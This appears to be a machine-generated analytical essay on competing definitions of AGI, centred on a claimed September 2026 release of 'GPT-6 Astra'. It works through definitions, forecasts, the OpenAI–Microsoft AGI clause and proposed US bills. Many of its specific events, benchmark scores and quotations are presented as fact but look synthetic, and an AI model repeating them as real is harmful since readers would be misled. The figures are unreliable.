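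Joscha Bach objected to how much text and computing power today's models need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason much better than we do after reading far less. This is stricter than asking a machine to match people, because a machine that learned from as much reading and practice as a bright teenager would fail.

Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes this reply and disagrees with both men. Forrester had published its own criteria in August 2025. They require an AGI to learn new skills, collaborate and build tools, and they divide AGI into stages. Forrester judged that Astra had just reached the first stage. It defines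 AGI as software that pursues goals "across domains", yet a system at the first stage need only be effective within one domain and under close supervision, a standard that many narrow systems would come close to meeting.

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus recalls that Goertzel and Legg both approved his definition of AGI, which requires human-like resourcefulness and reliability. All three rejected the September claims, but they used different tests despite accepting the same definition. Legg based his judgment on the work Astra could do, Goertzel on creativity and Marcus on robustness.

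### The ten-task bet

Marcus also had a more concrete test. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. They sort the tasks by the kind of person who could do them:

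- Ordinary adults could follow a new film and explain its plot and characters, do the same for a novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts could write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Only the most proficient people could write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, or turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

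A system that did everything in the first two groups would have completed six tasks and would still need two from the last group. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the standard towards superintelligence. The complaint is fair for some of these tasks, and hardly any human could complete eight tasks in total.

However, Marcus and Brundage say only what passing the ten-task test would show, and a machine that failed it might still be general. Similarly, someone who can lecture on French poetry in French certainly speaks the language, but so do many people who couldn't give that lecture.

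The conditions are fairly generous. The tasks shouldn't need ten completely separate systems, but developers may tailor a system to each task, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges decides whether a task is feasible, including tasks nobody has tried for lack of commercial interest. Marcus and Brundage left out robotics, so making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen isn't on the list.

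On the day of Astra's release, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. But two of Astra's results come close. One is its result on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires a player to work out new games, though they are much less varied than "almost any new video game". The other is its formalisation of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The mathematical task requires the same kind of work, but for 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics.

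### Which tests had Astra taken?

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found that neither executive had named a definition, a test or a pass mark.

Astra's results varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Astra had no direct results for some other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it.

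Most of the results come from tests that software can take by itself, such as mathematics, programming and computer use. The coffee test requires a robot and a stranger's house, and Nilsson's employment test requires a way to examine a machine in every kind of job. So the evidence is best for the tasks that are easiest to test, which are not necessarily the ones a general system would be most likely to fail.

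Some independent researchers and benchmark designers also thought the record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation, Live Science reported in October. If they are right, an ordinary user would get worse results. But prompt optimisation explains little of the 62.7% that Astra scored on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which no company had adapted to its own model.

### The same evidence under thirteen definitions

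The table applies the main definitions to the evidence as of September 2026. "Untested" means the definition is clear enough to test, but the available results don't settle whether GPT-6 Astra meets it.

| Definition | Verdict | Phrase that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's open-ended generality | Met | "Anything that can be described": they thought the models of 2023 already qualified |
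| Emerging AGI, in "Levels of AGI" | Met | "Emerging": ChatGPT reached this level in 2023 |
| Forrester's first stage | Met, in Forrester's judgement | "Under close supervision" |
| The DeepMind Institute's definition | Not met | "All the cognitive capabilities": the institute says current systems still fail at some basic tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Untested | "Most economically valuable work": the benchmarks cover only part of the economy |
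| Legg's minimal AGI | Untested | "Typically do": Legg judges that Astra falls short, but his two-stage test would have to confirm it |
| ARC Prize's definition | Untested | "Any skill": puzzle games are only one kind |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | Untested | "100%": one weak ability is enough to fail |
| Marcus's definition | Untested | "Reliability": Marcus calls robustness the key unknown |
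| Fridman's billion-dollar company | Untested | "Start and grow": a benchmark score can't show this |
| Competent AGI, in "Levels of AGI" | Cannot be decided as worded | "Most cognitive tasks": the framework has no list and leaves the required share open |
| OpenAI's other definition | Cannot be decided as worded | "Generally smarter" |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's preface of 2007 | Cannot be decided as worded | "A reasonable degree" |

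Astra meets three of the thirteen definitions, and those three require breadth with only modest competence. It clearly fails only the definition that requires everything. More testing could settle whether it meets the six that remain untested. For the last three, someone would first have to decide what the words in the definitions mean.

The table also makes the September headlines look less contradictory. Someone who uses Agüera y Arcas's definition of AGI could say it had arrived while Legg said it had not, without either being wrong about Astra.

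### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to find out how much of a dispute is about words. He uses an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. People who argue about this may agree completely about how the man and the squirrel moved.

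Chalmers's method is to ban the disputed word. The two sides then look for a part of their original disagreement that they can state without it. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly substantive; otherwise, it was probably verbal. Chalmers makes an exception for concepts so basic that we may have no other words for them. The moral "ought" might be one, but AGI is not, since everyone in this dispute can describe machines without the term.

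If the new sentence contains another disputed word, the two sides ban that too. When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label. We could use "AGI-1" for a machine that does what people typically can and "AGI-2" for one that outperforms them at most valuable work. If both sides then agree about which machines are AGI-1 and which are AGI-2, they disagree only about which meaning to call "AGI".

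Much of the September dispute depends on the word "AGI". Agüera y Arcas thinks language models can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, and Bach thinks they need far too much text and computing power, but both could be right. Apart from its use of "AGI", Huang's post mainly offers congratulations and gives a number of chips. People who agree about Astra can still disagree about whether AGI requires a body, or whether it should be compared with typical adults or with Einstein.

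If we use the charter's definition, Legg and OpenAI disagree about whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is a factual question, though hard to measure. If we use "generally smarter than humans", the dispute is mainly verbal. Astra is better than most people at mathematics and worse at other things, and the two sides could agree on how it compares at every task but still disagree about whether to call it generally smarter.

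### What they still disagree about

One real disagreement is about continual learning. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in the model or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that the scratchpad had proved surprisingly effective. Forrester says that what Astra learns "dies with the run" and that current models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months.

"Learn" might be ambiguous here, so we can avoid that word too. Suppose Astra and a new employee do the same office job for three months, and Astra may keep notes. We can then check whether Astra makes fewer mistakes in the third month than in the first, including in matters that nobody wrote down. An optimist about scratchpads and a sceptic should predict different results. If Astra improved as much as the employee, a sceptic who still said that it hadn't really learned would be disputing the meaning of the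 word.

Brockman says that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions to show its models how the company does things, and that a number of these now made Astra perform worse. He takes this as a sign that Astra can find better methods than its instructions describe. His account also suggests that adding written guidance doesn't always improve a model's work.

The parties also disagree about originality. Goertzel's view that Astra only does things faster fits Brockman's story about an OpenAI model that improved the design of a chip. Engineers found that many of its changes were already on their own list, but they would never have had time to make them. On the other side, Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra helped improve a mathematical result about gaps between prime numbers. The Navier–Stokes proof is stronger evidence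 that machines can be original, but an OpenAI model more capable than Astra found it.

Specialists could investigate this without using the word "creative" by giving Astra open problems in their fields, recording how much help it needed, and asking judges who didn't know the source whether its ideas were new and worth pursuing. We would learn something about Astra, but not whether AGI requires originality. On that point, Goertzel and Legg may just be using different standards.

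Reliability is the easiest of the three to test. Brockman says computer use has "really crossed the threshold" for him, and OpenAI expects people to hand over complex work across several programs. Marcus expects many failures in open-ended tasks. An employer could give Astra and human office staff the same month of ordinary requests, some of them badly worded, and count how often each got something seriously wrong. Brockman and Marcus could predict the results without mentioning AGI.

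### When the label has consequences

Someone might object that the choice of a definition can itself be a substantive question. A delivery company and its couriers may agree on every fact about the work, including who sets the hours and who owns the vans, and still go to court over whether the couriers are "employees", because the label decides whether they get holiday pay. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people seem to be describing something but are arguing about how a word should be used.

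Chalmers's method can deal with this case. If we ban the word "employee", the two sides still disagree about whether couriers should get holiday pay, which was the point of the argument. So the objection only rules out a careless use of the method, in which we dismiss a dispute as empty just because everyone agrees about the facts, even though they may still disagree about what to do.

Some of the September dispute was of this kind. Forrester advises its clients to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model", and says that this should change their next planning meeting. But the name doesn't change how many mistakes Astra makes. A company deciding whether to let it handle invoices needs to know its error rate, and can argue about that directly. The advice makes more sense as a way to get managers' attention, because those who ignored gradual improvements might notice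 a new word.

Marcus's complaint about "corporate fiat" is also partly about what should happen, because he objects to a chip company's chief executive settling a scientific question by announcement. Huang's supporters could reply that no scientific body owns the term and that companies may use it as they like. Even a complete record of what Astra can and can't do would not settle this disagreement.

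## What does the vagueness cost, and would a sharper term or no term be better?

In 2026, forecasters gave dates for AGI that were more than twenty years apart. On 25 November, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50% and gave 65% as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In a survey about six months earlier, the median expert expected AGI in 2050. Legg and the experts probably disagree about how quickly AI is improving, but they were also forecasting different events.

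### Two forecasts of two events

The survey appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute questioned a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting events. The median superforecaster gave a slightly earlier date for AGI, 2047. The institute's definition differs from Legg's in almost every respect:

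| | Legg's minimal AGI | The institute's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, with no gaps | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| People | Typical people | Professionals at the 90th percentile, as they performed in 2025 |
| Conditions | None on price or release | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
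| Who decides | A team that searches for gaps | More than half of the panel |
| Forecast | 65% before 2028 | 50% by 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

Most of these differences make the institute's event happen later. A machine that matched a typical adult at every cognitive task would be minimal AGI, but it would be worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer. If an accountant costs $50 an hour, a machine that does the same work for $300 fails the institute's definition and one that does it for $240 can pass, so a price cut alone could turn a system into AGI. The date also depends on how long sceptics take to change their minds, because the panel has to agree that AGI exists.

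The institute is more lenient in one respect, because it allows a machine to fail a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, whereas a machine with a single gap fails Legg's test. A system might outperform nearly all lawyers, accountants and editors but be unable to count the lines that meet at one point of a diagram. It could then be AGI by the institute's definition but not by Legg's.

The experts' median date of 2050 also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the two figures gives a 40% chance by 2050. Under the same condition, the experts put the chance at 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

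Even the institute describes AGI in two ways. Its main definition requires a machine better than about nine professionals in ten, but a footnote in the same report dates the milestone to the year when a system on the market first beats the best human results in nearly all non-physical work. Someone who read only the footnote would think that 2050 was the date for a machine better than the best human.

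### How much of the gap is about words?

Legg's other forecasts allow a rough estimate of this. If he thinks minimal AGI is more likely than not before 2028, his median date is 2027 at the latest, 23 years before the experts'. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI has to match the greatest human achievements, which is harder in most respects than meeting the institute's standard, so on his view machines should reach the institute's level of ability by about 2033. If we add three years for prices to fall and for the panel to agree, Legg would expect the institute's event by 2036. The different definitions would then explain nine of the 23 years, and disagreement about progress would explain the other fourteen.

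But an expert on the panel might explain the gap differently. Suppose she expects minimal AGI in 2035 and thinks machines will need another fifteen years to outperform good professionals in every office job. The difference in definitions then accounts for fifteen years of the gap, and she and Legg disagree by only eight years about minimal AGI. The institute didn't ask about minimal AGI, so we can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth. The experts did expect a long delay between success in one field and AGI. Their median date for a model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours was 2030, two decades before their date for AGI.

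Timing may also explain some of the gap. The panel answered in the spring, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Legg's figure was still 50% in September.

Demis Hassabis's forecast is a good reason not to put too much weight on definitions when explaining why people disagree about when AGI will arrive. He requires an AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, a much higher standard than Legg's, yet news reports in October 2026 said he expected it within three years. If definitions explained most of the disagreement, people with demanding definitions would usually give later dates.

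### A gap of 69 years in one survey

Legg has said that people with different dates for AGI are often using different definitions, which suggests that stating the definition would clear up much of the confusion. A large survey of AI researchers gives some reason to doubt this. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116.

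These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come at the same time or earlier, not 69 years later. Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them, so slow adoption doesn't explain the difference.

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. They point out that researchers asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, which may have reminded them how much some jobs involve. Perhaps people also think of "tasks" as the short, well-defined exercises that AI researchers use in tests, and of an "occupation" as everything a nurse does in a year. In the 2022 round of the survey, the forecast dates were 2060 for tasks and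 2164 for occupations. Both dates were much earlier in the next round, but they were still decades apart.

So people can be given the same definition and still imagine different events, and readers can still quote only one of the answers. In a comment on the online essay *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader argues that experts are "dramatically more conservative" about AGI than the heads of AI companies and cites the 2116 date, although the 2047 date would have made the contrast much weaker.

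### A contract that depended on AGI

Vagueness causes more problems when money depends on the term. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows one case through the companies' public statements. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

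OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it didn't specify how to measure this. Under a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, an early declaration of AGI would free OpenAI from its obligations, while Microsoft would benefit from a late one. In *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun notes that many people thought the clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI sooner.

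In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a more exact test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The report, which Willison quotes, relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Neither company had disclosed the agreement itself.

Profits are easier to count than cognitive tasks, but they have little to do with generality. A program that only designed successful drugs might earn $100 billion, while a machine that could do everything a person can might earn very little if competitors sold similar ones. The threshold also wasn't quite as exact as it sounds, because it depended on what the systems were *able* to earn. If OpenAI had made $20 billion and forecast another $80 billion, the two companies could still have disagreed about whether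 it had reached AGI.

The threshold makes more sense as a way to protect investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them what it had promised. The companies could have written that into the contract without mentioning AGI.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, but Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI.

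A panel reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't make the term any clearer. Microsoft didn't say in its announcement which definition the experts would apply or how they would be chosen. A panel using Legg's standard could have confirmed AGI years before one using Hassabis's. If the shared revenue had been $5 billion a year and the two panels had chosen dates two years apart, $10 billion would have depended on who sat on the panel, even if everyone agreed about what OpenAI's systems could do.

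The companies removed most of these problems in April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence for models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes from the wording that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. When OpenAI's president suggested just over four months later that AGI had arrived, the question didn't have to go to a panel.

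The companies replaced the definition of AGI with dates and a sum of money rather than a better definition. They could do this because they wanted to know when payments would stop. A legislator who wants to control dangerous machines can't simply use a date instead.

### AGI in American law

American legislators have used both "AGI" and "superintelligence", and their definitions overlap. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to set up a Pentagon committee on AGI. It defines AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems. It gives no number for "most" and doesn't specify which humans. The word "potential" is also unclear, since a weak system might have the potential to become a strong one with more training.

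In December, Congress provided for a similar committee in the annual defence act, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The section mentions AGI four times, but its list of definitions covers "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" and not AGI. Lawfare notes that the term is undefined and gives its own explanation of AGI as AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thinking.

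The omission probably does little harm. The committee's job is to study where AI is going, plan how the Pentagon might use it and report by January 2027. Its remit includes any system more advanced than existing ones, so its members can discuss a system without first agreeing on whether it is AGI. A strict definition might have led them to ignore a dangerous system that fell just short of it.

A definition matters more in a law that companies can be punished for breaking. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to government testing and fine those who didn't at least $1 million a day. The duty applies to any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer can work out whether it is covered. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence"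 much more loosely, but that term appears only where officials are asked to assess risks and propose options to Congress.

The computing threshold also has a drawback, because it measures the computation that goes into a system and not what the system can do. A developer with a better training method might produce a more capable model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations than a rival produces with 1.1 × 10²⁶, and only the rival would have to take part. The bill allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

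The most severe proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, has one of the loosest definitions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violating the ban.

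| Text | Term | What the system must do | What depends on the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604 | AGI | Have the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | What a committee studies |
| Defence act, section 1535 | AGI | Not defined | What a committee studies |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Superintelligence | Match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, work autonomously for long stretches, and perhaps alter itself in ways that escape control | Advice to Congress |
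| Sanders and Casar's summary | Superintelligence | Match or exceed people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or be able to disempower humanity | A ban, with prison terms |

Sanders and Casar's first test for superintelligence is, if anything, easier to meet than the test for AGI in S. 2604. Both use the words "match or exceed", but the superintelligence test applies them to "a broad range" of tasks, which could be far fewer than the "most" in the AGI test. Legg and many other researchers reserve "superintelligence" for machines far beyond human ability. A prosecutor who compared GPT-6 Astra with typical adults in mathematics, programming and translation could argue that the model was already illegal. The developer could answer that "human cognitive performance" means the performance of experts, or that these three fields aren't a broad range.

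The sponsors probably had something more powerful in mind. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", which leaves out those that match it. A full bill could also be more precise than a one-page summary, and it would need to be, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

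Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for people who draft or interpret such laws, assumes that AI has no single correct definition. The right choice depends on context, and it can affect who enforces a law and how far the law reaches. The same approach suits AGI. A committee that studies the future can manage with a loose term, but a ban needs one that lets a developer check, before training begins, whether a system is covered.

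### Driving to the Bay Area

Vagueness does have a defence. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared talk about AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. A driver leaving New York only needs to know that it is in the west. The passengers may want to go to different cities there, but they don't have to settle this for days. When they get close, they have to choose an exit, and they start to argue about which one to take.

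The vagueness of "AGI" matters more for forecasts as the predicted dates get closer. Suppose machines will meet one definition ten years before another. If the two dates are 40 and 50 years away, hardly anyone's plans depend on the difference. But if they are one and eleven years away, a student choosing a career would want to know which definition a forecaster is using.

On this view, the term was never a mistake. In the early 2000s, researchers used it to tell people that they wanted to build something much broader than a chess program, and a more exact definition would have added little.

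Toner accepts most of this. She writes that AGI "had a good run" and compares it to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas that looks like a single point from far away. Love and justice are fuzzy too, and we can still talk about them. She objects to the term because the best AI systems are now inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the word no longer points in one direction.

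She attributes the wide spread of definitions to AI's uneven progress, which could lead machines to meet some definitions long before others. In Irving's comparison, the passengers would discover that the places they had all been calling the Bay Area were hundreds of miles apart.

Arguments about what counts as AGI are therefore weaker evidence that it is near than the comparison suggests. People may argue more about a destination as they get closer, but if the definitions of AGI are far apart, we may be close to meeting some and nowhere near meeting others. People also argue about words for other reasons, such as a contract that pays one side to use them. The September dispute is good evidence that some machines now meet some of the definitions, but it doesn't show how long they will take to meet the rest.

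Toner imagines three people discussing AGI who think they mean the same thing. One means OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with some tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. Suppose a minister asks all three whether the country should prepare for AGI within five years. The first might answer that it is already here, the second that this is an emergency, and the third that there is no hurry. The minister would learn very little from their answers without asking what each meant by AGI.

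### Four ways to repair the damage

The simplest remedy is to keep the term and state the definition every time. The minister could then ask each adviser about the same machine. This takes a forecaster only a sentence or two, which is enough to specify even the price of the system and the year of the human performance it must beat, as the institute's definition does.

Readers may not remember the definition, though. A headline can fit "AGI by 2050" but not the 90th percentile, the 90% of tasks and the fivefold cost. Ajeya Cotra, whom Toner quotes, complains that "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" make people's eyes glaze over. The researchers' survey suggests that even people who have just read a definition may not take in what it implies. So a stated definition helps careful readers compare two forecasts, but it helps other readers much less.

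Another remedy is to divide AGI into levels, as Legg does with minimal and full AGI, and as *Levels of AGI* does with its scale from Emerging to Superhuman. A forecaster can then give a date for each level. Legg's forecasts are much more informative once we know he expects several years between minimal and full AGI. Someone who expects the gap to be thirty years can say so, and the two of them can discuss the gap itself.

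Levels don't work well for AI systems because these systems don't improve in a fixed order. One that does better than most professionals at mathematics may fail at something a typical adult can do, and a single level hides this. Legg makes a similar point in the Google DeepMind podcast, saying that if society puts machine intelligence on a single dimension, it will miss both the opportunities and the risks, because a system may be superhuman in one area and fragile in another. Each level also needs its own boundary, so a scale with three vague boundaries gives people more to argue about than a scale with one, although each argument may matter less.

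Toner prefers to name specific milestones. She thinks people often say "AGI" because they expect a sudden change in the world, and she wants them to specify what would cause it. Her examples are quite different from one another:

- AI that fully automates AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.
- AI as adaptable as people could lead to massive and permanent job losses.
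- Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips, so it could do without us.
- Conscious AI, or AI that matters morally for some other reason, should change how we treat it.

The word "AGI" covers all of these, even though they could arrive decades apart and in any order. A government that feared unemployment would watch for the second, while one that worried about losing control would care more about the first and third.

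Forecasters can also check a prediction about a specific milestone sooner than a date for AGI, which nobody can check until the panel votes. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had apparently expected slower progress, and they could find this out within weeks.

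However, a milestone can be vague too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), part of a regular series of AI forecasts, uses one called Automated Coder. An AI reaches it if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so somebody has to guess what it would do. Despite its name, the milestone could also be reached while coding was still far from automated. If AI contributed 60% of the value of a company's programming and its engineers 40%, the company would rather lose the engineers, but it would still need them badly.

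The bigger problem is that a list of milestones may leave out whatever turns out to matter. Forecasters can avoid this by predicting AI's effects instead of its abilities. Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" covers any AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, even if it lacks many human abilities. The institute's survey uses a ten-level scale of effects. The experts gave AI a 35% chance of being comparable by 2040 to the technology of the century, such as electricity, and a 24% chance of being comparable to the technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

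These forecasts avoid arguments about what counts as cognitive, but people may disagree about whether a change is on the scale of electricity or agriculture. Effects depend on laws, prices and habits as well as on the machines, so someone who wants to know what AI can do would learn little from them. The effects may also be hard to measure as they happen. Toner reports that some of the people who have thought most about this expect huge transformations that may not show up clearly in economic statistics.

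The most radical remedy is to drop the term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids it because he finds it too religious and too close to science fiction, and has used "powerful AI" instead. But "powerful" is at least as vague as "general", and people who adopted the new phrase would soon be asking how powerful an AI has to be and at which tasks.

For people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go, Toner suggests "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence" if they need a single word. She admits that superintelligence is vague too, but thinks it is still distant enough to give a useful direction. That advantage lasts only as long as people don't use the word for something nearer. A reader replied that bad definitions of superintelligence were already appearing, and the bills support this. Hawley and Blumenthal had already defined it partly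 as matching people across most tasks, and Sanders and Casar later proposed a ban on something that sounds very much like AGI.

Dropping the term would also remove a useful signal. Sun thinks "AGI" works better as a sign of shared beliefs than as a technical milestone. People who say they are building AGI signal that they expect machines to overtake us soon, and "powerful AI" doesn't convey this as well. She argues that waiting for a single moment when AGI arrives makes people swing between complacency and doom, as talk of tipping points does in climate debates. Yet she expects to keep saying "building AGI" herself because it is convenient shorthand.

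She also described how AGI would probably arrive, and her description fits September 2026 fairly well. She said a company would declare it, people would argue online about whether it counted, and the world would otherwise look much the same as the day before.

Legg expects the problem to go away on its own. He says in the podcast that some years from now, people will have a system that can write poetry, plan a holiday and learn a card game they have just made up. He thinks they will call it AGI because its generality will seem obvious, and they may argue less about the definition. That could well happen, since most words get their meaning from use rather than from formal definitions. But by then people would already have made most of the decisions that now depend on the word's meaning, and a company signing a ten-year contract in 2026 would still have to specify what it meant by AGI.
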